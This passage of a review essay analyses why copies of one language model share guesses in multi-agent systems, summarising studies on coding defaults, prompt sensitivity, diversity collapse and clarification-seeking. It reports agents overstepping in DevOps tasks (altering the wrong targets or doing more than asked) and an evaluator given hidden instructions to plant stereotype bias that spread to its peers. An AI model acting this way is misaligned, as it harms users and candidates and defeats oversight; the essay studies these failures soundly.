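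Pu and colleagues' tests with a wide range of software tools give a cleaner comparison, because every reference model had solved each original task at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the originals in at least one of three attempts, but only 14 percent of the 50 altered versions classed as outcome-critical. Lack of skill can't explain a drop that large. But Pu and colleagues chose these 50 versions because attempts on them failed, so the figure is weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

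Without the missing information, GPT-5.2 failed all three attempts at each of 31 outcome-critical programming tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at least once on 45 percent of them and Gemini 3 Pro on 26 percent. Some of this difference may come from skill or from how thoroughly each model searched the code, but it means that a gap's class, such as outcome-critical, depends partly on which agent is doing the task.

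Anthropic's account of its research system is the only evidence here from real delegation. Two of the three subagents researching semiconductors duplicated each other's work, so even a good reading can be wasteful in a research job if subagents share it. Anthropic's multi-agent systems already use about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model processes) as an ordinary chat. The post doesn't say how often subagents duplicated work, and it describes early versions of a system that ran on 2025 models.

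The same post also describes a case closer to the database job. Human testers found that the early agents consistently chose web pages written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic gives this as an example of a subtle bias that people catch and automated tests can miss. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped correct it.

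## Which way the defaults lean and how far wording moves them

A shared guess can steer the combined result only if the model's default leans in some direction and keeps leaning that way across different briefs. Most of the evidence on both points comes from programming, where researchers can check which of several workable solutions a model chose. The experiments tested single models or single agents, so applying their results to subagents is again an assumption.

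### A lean towards familiar tools

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested how models choose libraries (packages of ready-made code) and programming languages, two choices that programming requests often leave open. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM. The researchers have since revised the paper, but its results still describe models released between November 2022 and November 2024.

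For the library test, each model wrote three answers to each of 525 Python tasks. The prompt required at least one external library but didn't name any. All eight models used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. Each model used between 32 and 39 libraries altogether. The reference solutions used only 34, though Twist and colleagues call the models' range a lack of diversity.

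Comparing the models' answers with the reference solutions task by task gives better evidence of a lean. In 35 to 45 percent of the tasks where a model used NumPy, depending on the model, the reference solution did not use it. The model's program may still work, but somebody has to install and maintain a large library for what may be a simple calculation. The models also chose older tools over newer ones. Pandas appeared in 58 percent of tasks, while Polars, a newer library with similar functions, appeared in none.

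For the language test, each of the eight models wrote the initial code for five projects, 100 times each. Twist and colleagues chose projects for which they consider Python a poor choice because it runs slowly or gives little control over memory. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, which is designed for such work. Seven models mostly used Python for a low-latency trading platform, and GPT-4o-mini used it all 100 times. The prompt specified low latency and didn't mention a quick prototype, for which Python would be a reasonable choice.

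The exact rates are less certain than they look. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder used C++ all 100 times it wrote a library for parallel processing. When Twist and colleagues repeated the task at four temperatures, the model mostly used Python at each.

More recent models have strong defaults too. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) reports that agents converge on the same designs when they write libraries, and illustrates this with six libraries from each of two current models, Astra and Fable. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents, with models from two companies, on six small decisions in a web service, such as whether to write identifiers as integers or how to name a field. With no earlier code to follow, the agents made the default choice in 359 of 360 runs, and all four had the same default on every decision. Forty subagents would probably agree on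 such details without any instruction. Most of these choices are harmless unless the principal has a house style.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) shares two authors with the library study and looks at real pull requests (sets of proposed changes to existing programs). It finds that agents' choices follow the norms of each language, such as React in TypeScript and NumPy and pandas in Python, and concludes that agents don't choose libraries arbitrarily. This is reassuring about quality, but a lean towards popular tools would produce the same pattern, since a norm is whatever most people already use.

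### Recommending one thing and using another

Twist and colleagues also asked the models to list the best languages for each project. For the trading platform, seven models put C++ first and the eighth put Rust first, but none of the eight used its first choice most often when writing code. Across all 40 combinations of model and project, the top recommendation matched the most used language in only seven.

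The models therefore had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when they wrote the code. A short instruction often changed that. GPT-4o-mini wrote the trading platform in Python all 100 times by default, but in C++ all 100 times when prompted to list the best languages first and use the list to decide. Twist and colleagues tried three instructions of this kind with two models on the five projects, and the top-ranked language became the most used one in 23 of 30 cases. Changing the temperature had little effect.

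This kind of default is easy to correct because the better answer is common knowledge among programmers. Listing the possible meanings of "inactive" might make a subagent consider 24 months, but it couldn't show that this firm uses 24.

### Along with the experts, but further

A default that agrees with expert opinion would be less worrying. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of models with those of 73 software experts on 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in number of comments, division into functions, efficiency or readability. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strong preference for the first program) to 5 (strong preference for the second), with no neutral point.

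Before using the rating scale, Mokhova and colleagues had 13 models choose between the two options twice, once from a short description and once from the code itself. The two choices matched only 27 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25 percent for gpt-5-mini. Random choices would match half the time, so these models mostly preferred one kind of program when they read a description and the opposite kind when they saw the code. Some smaller models scored much higher because they chose by letter rather than by program. Qwen3-8B's choices matched 90 percent of the time, but when the researchers swapped the two options, it kept choosing the same letter and so never chose the same program.

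Five of the more consistent models then used the experts' rating scale. Most of them chose almost only the two ends, while the experts' ratings were more spread out. The ratings partly agreed in direction. The rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.42 for Qwen3-Coder, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Gpt-5-mini was the exception. It used each point on the scale about as often as the experts did, but not for the same pairs. Its ratings differed from the mean of the three experts' ratings by an average of 1.85 points, while two experts rating the same pair differed by an average of 1.74. A rating is normally closer to a group's mean than to any one member's rating, so comparing these two numbers understates how much gpt-5-mini disagreed with the experts.

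One pair contained two programs for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a short one that was slow with large numbers and a longer one that was faster. Two experts rated the pair 1, preferring the short program. The third rated it 3, a slight preference for the faster one, because large inputs would make the short one too slow. Gpt-5-mini preferred the short program as strongly as the scale allowed and justified this by assuming small or moderate numbers. The problem description didn't give the size of the numbers, and the third expert and the model had guessed differently.

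Experts disagree, so knowing which way a default leans doesn't tell us whether it suits a particular principal. If two thirds of programmers prefer short code and one third prefer fast code, forty contractors would include about 13 who prefer fast code. Forty copies of a model that always follows the majority would include none, and a principal who wanted fast code would get short code every time. This conclusion assumes that models write the kind of code they rate highly, because Mokhova and colleagues measured how models rated finished code, not what they wrote. Their results on descriptions and code give some reason to doubt that assumption.

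### What incidental words change

Defaults this strong would matter less if they changed whenever the prompt did. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only the words around it. In 46,535 runs, they tested 15 configurations of models including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 11 programming tasks that several algorithms can solve. Each prompt contained at most one small cue, drawn from 19 types, such as a role for the model, a kind of project, a remark that memory is scarce or a meaningless reference number. A program then identified the algorithm in each answer.

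One task was to list the contents of a tree-shaped data structure in order. Recursion, in which a function calls itself, appeared in 89 percent of the answers when the cue was for readable code and in none when it was for low memory use. Every answer passed the tests in both conditions, so test results alone would not have revealed the change.

For each model, task and type of cue, Narula and colleagues measure the share of answers that use a given algorithm under each cue, then take the largest difference between any two cues. Among the five commercial models, this difference had a median of 40 percentage points and reached 100 in some cases. GPT-4o had a median of 0 but a mean of 38, because its choice didn't change at all on about half the combinations and often changed a lot on the rest.

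The measure tends to overstate the effect because it takes the largest of several differences, which favors chance variation. The commercial models answered each prompt only five times, so a single unusual answer changes a share by 20 percentage points. Even at a temperature of zero, about 17 percent of the prompts produced more than one algorithm across repeated runs.

The biggest shifts are probably real, however. Narula and colleagues ran six of the prompts 20 times each with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and for each prompt, each model chose the same algorithm every time. One of these results contradicted the main experiment, in which GPT-4o had used three algorithms in five runs when told to act as a computer science professor. Narula and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model between the two experiments.

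Most shifts followed the meaning of the cue. A remark about memory led to methods that save memory, which is probably what a person who mentions memory wants. Irrelevant cues, such as a team name or a colour theme, moved the choice by 26 points on average, though the median was zero. On the Fibonacci task, such labels made the answers more alike. One memory-saving method accounted for 35 percent of the answers without a label and 68 to 84 percent with a meaningless identifier.

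Narula and colleagues compared several ways of telling the model that speed was critical, all on the Fibonacci task. Without the cue, no answer used the fastest method. With it, 41 percent did when the cue was a plain sentence, but only 14 percent did when it was in capital letters. Each figure rests on about 35 answers, so chance may explain part of the gap. Narula and colleagues conclude that meaning drives the shifts and typography adds almost nothing, but the gap is too wide to support the claim about typography.

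The same cue can also affect models differently. On the Fibonacci task, the professor's role led Claude Sonnet 4 to use a sophisticated method correctly every time. GPT-5 attempted that method in four of five runs and failed the tests in all five. Gemini 3 Flash used the simplest method and passed. Naming the algorithm in the prompt was the most reliable remedy. The models then used it in 118 of 120 runs, and all 120 programs passed.

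### When the whole request is reworded

An orchestrator usually restates the task in its own words rather than only adding a cue. Iftikhar and Rausch (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, tested the effect of rewording on two software designs, one for hospital billing and one for a network of weather sensors. They wrote three versions of each request with the same content, and asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a diagram of the program's parts. With three prompting methods and ten repeats, this produced 540 diagrams.

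Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced much the same diagram each time it received the same wording, but rewording the prompt could change the diagram a lot. In the sensor task with a plain prompt, it scored 0.63 for finding the right basic components with the first wording and about 0.10 with the other two, where 1 is a perfect match with an expert's design. Gemini 2.5 Flash's diagrams varied both between wordings and between repeats of the same wording. GPT-4o-mini's diagrams hardly varied in either case, and its scores were identical for all three wordings. But it wasn't more accurate, and Iftikhar and Rausch describe its errors as systematic.

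The study's summary figures don't fit this description well. Iftikhar and Rausch calculate a stability index, in which 1 means no variation between wordings or repeats. With plain prompts, Claude scores 0.77 and Gemini 0.905, although the researchers call Gemini the most variable of the three models. The scores for each wording support the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o-mini better than the index does. The study is also small, all three models are old, and the researchers graded the designs themselves.

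The expert's sensor design used the Observer pattern, a standard arrangement in which one part of a program automatically notifies others when something changes. None of the models used it in any of the 270 sensor diagrams, under any wording or method tested. The prompts never named the pattern, because the test was whether the models would include it without being told that the system needed it.

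Existing code can override even a nearly unanimous default, and can do so more dependably than new wording. In a second condition of *Precedent or Intent?*, the program already had six similar parts, all built the opposite way from the agents' default. The agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. With no existing code to follow, they had chosen their default just as often.

### Forty briefs, one style

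What follows about the 40 databases is inference, and it depends on how the orchestrator writes the briefs.

If the orchestrator writes each subagent's brief from scratch, the wording will vary. One brief might mention the cost of storage, another a privacy rule, and a third the need to keep customers who could return. Since the models in Narula and colleagues' experiment mostly followed the meaning of such remarks, the first brief might produce a shorter cutoff and the third a longer one. The guesses would then vary more than they would across forty draws from a single prompt.

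If the orchestrator uses one template for every brief, a remark in it about storage costs would shift every cutoff in the same direction. Adding the region's name to each brief probably wouldn't restore much variety, and the Fibonacci result suggests that a neutral label could even reduce it.

The table uses invented figures to show how much this matters for three ways of writing the briefs. Suppose a subagent chooses a cutoff of either 12 or 24 months. Half of all reasonable wordings make it choose 12 with probability 0.9, and the other half make it choose 12 with probability 0.1. In the middle row, the orchestrator words each brief separately, but its habits put nine out of ten briefs in the same half. The last column applies the earlier formula for the effective number of agents, counting each wrong cutoff as an error.

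| How the orchestrator writes the briefs | Wrong databases, on average | Usual outcome | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty unrelated wordings | 20 | about 17 to 23 wrong | 40 |
| Forty wordings in one style | 20 | about 33 wrong or about 7 wrong | 2.4 |
| One template | 20 | about 36 wrong or about 4 wrong | 1.5 |

Varied wording makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average. It also doesn't help with a model like GPT-4o-mini in the design study, whose default stayed the same under every rewording. The middle row may be the most realistic, since an orchestrator is a language model with its own habits of phrasing. It might write forty briefs that look different to a person but still bias the subagents in the same direction.

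Scattered cutoffs would at least be easier for the orchestrator to notice than near agreement caused by a stray remark in a template.

If nobody has given the orchestrator the 24-month rule, the next best source might be an old clean-up script containing the rule in each database. The subagents would have to find the script, and how much an agent reads depends on its settings. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, GPT-5.6 Luna read 15 files of a library at high reasoning effort but 2 at low effort. If the script dated from a trial that used a six-month cutoff, the subagents would probably copy that cutoff instead.

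## Whether group discussion or mixed models break the shared guess

A designer can vary what forty copies guess by rewording their briefs. The designer can also add agents, use new random seeds, assign different roles, let the agents discuss their answers, or run them on different models. Whether any of these changes helps depends on why the agents agree.

Agents may agree before reading each other's work because they have a shared prior, which comes from running on one model with similar briefs. They may also start with different answers and converge by reading each other's work. Only a shared prior can affect the database job, since no subagent sees what the other 39 did. Both can affect a panel of reviewers that meets for several rounds, and a measurement after the last round can't separate their effects.

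### Copies with different roles

*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026) measured how similar agents' reasoning was before they had read one another's, so the similarity can't come from converging during discussion. Three copies of Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, played a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert. Each wrote a short piece of reasoning on each of 100 school maths questions. An encoder model then turned each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The average cosine similarity between two agents' embeddings was 0.888, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

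Patel also reports an "effective rank", which for three agents runs from 1 (identical) to 3 (unrelated). The rank was 2.17, which Patel interprets as the three copies being about as varied as two separate lines of reasoning. On harder competition problems, the similarity rose to about 0.90 and the rank fell to 2.09.

These figures lack a baseline. Two people who solved the same problem would also write about the same quantities and operations, and Patel accepts that the encoder's scores partly reflect topic rather than reasoning. A different encoder gave a similarity of 0.908 on half the questions. Patel also used the embeddings to give more weight to the votes of unusual agents, and making the embeddings less similar didn't help. Accuracy was 87 percent with the original embeddings and 83 percent after a mathematical adjustment forced their similarity to zero. A repeat run gave 85 and 84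 percent, so most of that gap is probably noise.

### Counting effective channels

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, ask how many separate sources of evidence a group contains. They call each source an effective channel. Two agents that reason almost identically make up one channel, and two that take different routes make up two. Their estimate, *K*\*, does not require the correct answers:

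1. Embed every agent's output and scale each embedding to length 1.
2. Put the cosine similarities of all pairs in a square table and divide it by the number of agents.
3. Find the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1 and show how evenly the outputs spread over separate directions.
4. Calculate *K*\* = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σ λ log₂ λ.

For two agents with similarity *c*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *c*)/2 and (1 − *c*)/2. *K*\* is 2 if the outputs are unrelated, 1 if they are identical, and 1.22 if *c* is 0.9. Patel's effective rank uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, which gives small differences more weight. Three agents whose similarities were all 0.888 would have a *K*\* of about 1.4, well below Patel's effective rank of 2.17. Both measures are based on how similar the text is, so they differ from the effective number of agents in the earlier formula, which depends on correlated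 errors.

Yang, Qu and colleagues also model why gains shrink as a group grows. If each new channel has a probability α of supplying evidence that the group lacks, the uncertainty left after *K* channels is at most

(1 − α)^*K*

of what it was at the start. With α = 0.3, four channels leave 24 percent and eight leave 6 percent. Extra copies of one model hardly increase *K*, so their benefit should run out early.

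They tested this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven sets of questions with known answers, covering maths, logic, medicine and common sense. Groups of 2 to 16 agents either voted without contact or debated for four rounds. The table gives the number of voters each kind of group needed to match 16 plain copies, its best accuracy at any size (in percent), and its *K*\* on ARC, a set of science questions. The figures for copies are averages over the three models.

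| Group | Voters needed | Best by vote | Best by debate | *K*\* on ARC, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copies | 16 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 1.20 |
| Copies with personas | 8 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 1.35 |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 1.25 |
| Different models with personas | 2 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 1.52 |

Groups built on one model stopped improving at about four agents, and varied groups at about eight. Debate was hardly better than voting. Using different models raised the best voting accuracy by 6 points, and using different models with personas raised it by 11. Because the voters never read one another's answers, these gains show that mixing models can weaken a shared prior, at least on questions of this kind.

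The last column fits the theory less well. On ARC, personas raised *K*\* three times as much as different models did, but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for different models. Some of the variety that *K*\* counts must therefore be in expression that doesn't affect the answer. Yang, Qu and colleagues acknowledge that only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably helps, and nobody can identify those without knowing the answers.

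Their best-known result, that two varied agents can match 16 copies, also calls for caution. If a coin toss settles disagreements between two voters, the accuracy of their vote is just the average of their individual accuracies, so voting alone can't have produced the two-agent group's advantage. It may have come from the choice of models, the personas, or the rule for ties. The baseline is also the average of three models, so the result doesn't show that a mixture would beat copies of the best one.

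### What happens when agents read one another

The experiments by Ganesh and colleagues allow convergence, because every worker reads a summary or transcript of the others' work before its next round. Each worker returns a numerical score along with its written reasons, and the paper tracks the scores through five rounds with three measures:

- *conformity*: the variance of the workers' scores falls from one round to the next;
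- *polarization*: their mean score moves closer to one end of the scale;
- *inertia*: the mean changes less than it did between the previous two rounds.

If four reviewers rate a program from 1 to 5, they might give 2, 3, 3 and 4 in the first round, then 3, 4, 4 and 4, and then 4 each. The variance falls from 0.5 to 0.19 to 0, the mean rises from 3 to 3.75 to 4, and the second rise is smaller than the first. Ganesh and colleagues define homogenization as the combination of these three patterns, so these scores would qualify. But honest reviewers would produce the same scores if the program had improved between rounds. The measures describe how a group settles, so showing that it settled on something wrong requires other evidence.

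Ganesh and colleagues found all three patterns in each of their applications. In most set-ups the variance fell by about half or more. The mean moved up to half a point towards an end of the scale, and its last change was less than about a fifth of its first. Polarization was weakest in hiring. They ran nine models on the programming task and seven on the other two, with ten trials of each set-up.

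In the programming experiment, the orchestrator wrote code from 280 partial programs designed to make security flaws likely. Four reviewers, all copies of one model, examined the code's security, correctness, efficiency and readability, and the orchestrator revised it in response. A standard scanning tool then checked the code for vulnerabilities. The rate of vulnerabilities fell overall, by as much as half for some models. However, some kinds became more common among programs that the reviewers scored at least 3 on average. Two of these, unsafe redirection to other web addresses and unsafe handling of text written to log files, increased with several models.

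Both causes seem to contribute. A flaw that the orchestrator keeps writing and its reviewers keep missing looks like a shared blind spot. Ganesh and colleagues also find that the reviewers' scores drifted upwards over the rounds and no longer changed when the orchestrator reintroduced flaws, which they attribute to the interaction.

The hiring experiment had no orchestrator, so four evaluators with different roles read one another's assessments directly. Ganesh and colleagues generated 200 pairs of job descriptions and résumés. They then made 40 versions of each résumé, 8,000 in all, with hobbies, languages and activities that suggested different genders and ethnic groups. For two rounds, one evaluator had hidden instructions to favour candidates who fit stereotypes about the occupation. Its bias spread to the other three and persisted after the instructions were removed. The instructions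 affected the final scores much more when they were given in two early rounds than in two late ones.

Unlike a shared prior, a planted bias starts with only one agent, so this experiment is good evidence of convergence. But it may exaggerate how easily an ordinary opinion spreads, because the biased evaluator also had hidden instructions to write with authority and avoid words such as "might" and "perhaps".

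Ganesh and colleagues simulated peer review of 1,950 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. Three reviewer agents scored each paper from 1 to 10, a fourth agent summarised the discussion, and a fifth replied as the paper's author. The gap between the best- and worst-rated research areas widened over the rounds, and different models favoured and disfavoured the same areas. Some areas may have had weaker submissions, so the gap alone doesn't prove unfairness. A preference that appears with every model probably existed before the discussion, but the gap widened during it.

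### Why new seeds and mixed models did not help

Each of the ten trials used a new random seed. Ganesh and colleagues found that the programs' scores and text changed from trial to trial but the same failures recurred, and they describe the variety as superficial. Separate draws from a shared prior would produce this pattern.

They also tried mixed groups, where certain vulnerabilities still grew, the planted bias still spread, and the gaps between research areas still widened. They conclude that models from different families have the same blind spots, which fits the earlier findings on correlated errors between families.

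The mixing was more limited than that conclusion suggests. In the programming experiment, one model wrote the code and another supplied all four reviewers. In peer review, three models filled the roles of author, summariser and reviewer, so the three reviewers were still copies of one model. Only the hiring panel combined different models among the agents who gave the scores, and it tested a bias that one agent had introduced. The programming result does show that reviewers built on a different model can miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. None of the experiments tested whether four reviewers built on different models would have caught more. Ganesh and colleagues also focus on whether the failures persisted in mixed groups, and failures could persist but be smaller.

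### Whether the two papers conflict

Yang, Qu and colleagues report large gains from mixing models, while Ganesh and colleagues report that it fails. Both can be right, because the first group measures average accuracy over many questions and the second looks for particular failures that survive the whole process.

Suppose three models each answer 30 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions wrongly. On 10 percent of the questions, all three are wrong because they share a blind spot, and their other errors are independent. If copies of one model always repeat its answers, a majority vote among them is wrong 30 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent for a vote among the three models. Yang, Qu and colleagues would record a gain of nearly 9 points. But the errors from the blind spot remain and now make up almost half of the total, so Ganesh and colleagues would find that the group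 still fails in the same places. Their programming results follow this pattern, with fewer vulnerabilities overall and more of certain kinds.

The amount of contact may explain little of the disagreement between the two papers. One used four rounds of debate and the other used five rounds of discussion, and in the first paper varied groups did about as well by debating as by voting. However, no member of those debates was told to mislead the others, and the groups could check their answers by reasoning. A group voting on whether a program is ready to use can't check its answer that way.

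The gains also come from small models that often make different mistakes on school-level questions, while the failures come from much newer and larger models. If stronger models make more similar mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found, mixing them may help less, though neither paper tests this directly.

### Structure or model

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, attribute the loss of diversity more to the structure of the interaction than to the model. In most of their experiments, a few copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a research topic and then wrote one proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics for every set-up. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which has the same formula as *K*\*, but applied it to the proposals from separate sessions rather than to the agents within one group. A low score therefore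 means that separate groups wrote similar proposals.

With all topics pooled, groups of junior researchers working as equals scored 8.08, groups with a leader scored 6.93, and groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. This doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that groups with a leader collapse almost as much as the expert groups. The scores within single topics support that claim better, at 2.76 for juniors, 2.29 for groups with a leader and 2.20 for experts. A judge model rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher for quality but the juniors' proposals as more workable.

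The transcripts suggest how a leader narrows the discussion. In groups with a leader, later contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening message, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker in groups of equals. Open disagreement appeared in fewer than 1 percent of the sessions with a leader. An orchestrator is in a similar position, because its brief frames the work before any subagent writes anything.

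Increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the average diversity score within a topic only slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues divide these scores by the number of agents and report that efficiency fell from 1.03 to 0.47. That overstates the problem, because a group writes one proposal whatever its size. For efficiency to stay constant, 50 proposals from groups of seven would have to be more than twice as diverse as 50 from groups of three, and there is no reason to expect that.

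Blind writing, in which every agent writes down its ideas before reading anyone else's, is meant to prevent early convergence. In Chen and colleagues' most controlled comparison, it lowered the diversity of the final proposals from 3.13 to 2.67 among agents with senior personas, with a drop on every topic, and made no clear difference among juniors. This may be because copies with the same prior write down much the same ideas when working alone, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Chen and colleagues still recommend blind writing because it produced more diversity at the start of a discussion.

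Chen and colleagues' test of mixed models complicates their case that group structure causes the collapse in diversity. When the agents played experts, groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had a Vendi score of 2.94, a third higher than the 2.20 for groups of copies of one model. Groups with a leader gained 15 percent, which was not statistically significant, and junior groups gained nothing in a test on five topics. Chen and colleagues take this uneven pattern as evidence that structure is the cause. But a larger test of junior groups, on all 20 topics, found a score of 3.40 for mixed models and 2.76 for copies, with an increase on 19 topics. The five-topic test may also have understated the diversity of the mixed groups, because they had 25 proposals per topic, half as many as the copies, and the Vendi score tends to rise with the number of proposals.

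Both structure and model affect the result. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 stayed in a narrow range of ideas under every structure they tried, which they attribute to the model's prior.

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk without a task for up to 1,000 rounds. They use "semantic collapse" for a conversation whose range of meaning narrows or stops expanding, whereas Richter and Papadakis use it for samples that all follow one reading. The agents' vocabulary kept growing, but their meaning stayed close to where it began. None of 13 remedies, including personas, more agents, mixed models and prompts that asked for variety, reliably restored a wider range.

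Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, about 36-fold, but its conversations moved even less from their starting point. Training a model to be more diverse made separate conversations differ, but only because each one broke down into its own repeated nonsense.

A single model continuing its own text levelled off in much the same way, so this kind of narrowing may not require discussion between agents, although rereading earlier text may still be part of the cause. More encouragingly for mixed groups, a classifier could still tell which model had written a passage after hundreds of rounds, so the models had not all converged. The study had only three runs for most conditions and could have missed a moderate benefit from mixing models. It also used free conversation, in which there is no principal whose wishes the agents could misread.

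### What the group can do about the 24 months

All the remedies are less likely to work when the missing fact is outside the group. The answer to a maths question follows from the question, so agents that reason differently may each find part of the solution. The firm's 24 months does not follow from the brief, since another firm could have sent the same brief and meant 12. In the terms of Yang, Qu and colleagues, no channel supplies the missing evidence, so α is zero and (1 − α)^*K* stays at 1 however many channels there are.

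Adding subagents or changing seeds only produces more draws from the same distribution. Personas can change a guess. A subagent acting as a records manager might keep accounts longer than one acting as a storage engineer, much as remarks about memory changed the choice of algorithm in the study by Narula and colleagues. But the orchestrator has to choose the roles, and it doesn't know which one resembles the firm.

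Mixing models can help if their defaults differ. Suppose the orchestrator gives half the databases to a second model that chooses 24 months 60 percent of the time. The average number of wrong databases falls from 36 to 26. If the second model instead most often chooses 6 months, and chooses 24 only 10 percent of the time, the average stays at 36. In both cases, the cutoffs differ much more often than with one model, so an orchestrator that sees them is more likely to notice the ambiguity.

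Discussion could easily make the problem worse. If the subagents compare answers and all adopt the most common one, the few databases with the right cutoff become wrong as well.

Group discussion could help much more if one subagent had found the firm's retention policy in its database, since a single message could then correct the other 39. But the hiring panel adopted a planted bias through the same kind of exchange, so the subagent should send the policy itself along with its conclusion.

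## Whether asking, or stating assumptions, recovers the principal's intent

If the firm never wrote down its 24-month rule, only a person there can supply it. An agent can ask for the number before it acts, or it can state the number it assumed and let the firm correct it. Tools that ask only when several drafts disagree won't ask about a guess that every copy of the model shares, so the agents need some other reason to ask.

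### How often agents ask

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. They wrote 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release, based on documented incidents, security flaws and the behaviour of real tools. Each task had 32 versions of the instruction, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or live system. The agents could act without anyone's approval, and a program with fixed rules checked what the agents had changed.

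The table shows the percentage of all runs that ended in each way. A harness is the program that runs the model, gives it tools and returns the results. "Overstepped" means the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed.

| Harness and model | Acted safely | Overstepped | Asked | Stopped without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 12.6 |
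| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 7.0 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 28.2 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 18.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

The paper's abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs crossed a boundary, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27 to 46 percent. DeepSeek-v4 had more safe results and more harmful results than any other model, because it acted in 83 percent of runs and almost never asked.

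Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis, a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues conjecture that it asked more in Codex because that harness has an explicit tool for asking the user, which makes asking an obvious option. They didn't test this by adding or removing such a tool, and Haiku's rate differed much less between harnesses. The extra asking didn't make the model's actions safer, since it overstepped 68 percent of the times it acted in Codex and 56 percent in OpenCode. If the conjecture is right, subagents without such a tool, like those in Claude Code, are less likely to ask.

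Agents asked more often as the target became less exact, but about equally often whether or not a mistake would affect a live system. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent that can see several old branches can ask which one the user means, whereas knowing only that an action is dangerous doesn't give it a specific question to ask. An agent has less to go on when the user omits a cutoff than when the user omits a branch name, because a database doesn't list 12 and 24 months as options.

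Research agents ask even less. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected questions that three junior researchers put to a research agent over two weeks. In 176 cases, the researcher's final question included something missing from the first, usually a technical term, a preference about the answer, or a limit such as a period or place. The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and sorted the agents' responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the omission.

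When all three kinds of information were missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 percent of runs, depending on the benchmark. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two smaller models trained for research, asked in at most 2 percent. The three agents showed no sign of noticing that information was missing in 48 to 93 percent of runs. On one benchmark, Tongyi's answers met 33 percent of the original question's requirements, down from 84 percent. Wen and colleagues also checked the other two agents' citations, which supported the text about as well as before. Checking the sources would therefore not have warned a reader that the answer addressed a different question.

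### Which gaps a question would close

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, estimate how much the agents' questions would have helped if someone had answered them. They ran five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks, with complete instructions and with six incomplete versions, for 20,160 runs in total. Each incomplete version was either ambiguous or silent about the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints. Constraints include what an agent may access and what it must preserve, so the firm's 24-month rule is one.

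A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed every constraint. For each run, the estimate is

estimated success = (1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*.

*C* is 1 if the agent asked for information or permission and 0 if it didn't, and *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't. *F* is the success rate of the same model and harness on the same task with complete instructions. A run is scored *F* if the agent asked and *J* otherwise. This is generous to agents that ask, because a single question rarely recovers everything that is missing. The table gives averages over all models and harnesses, in percent.

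| Gap in the instructions | Finished | Succeeded | Succeeded, if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal, missing | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
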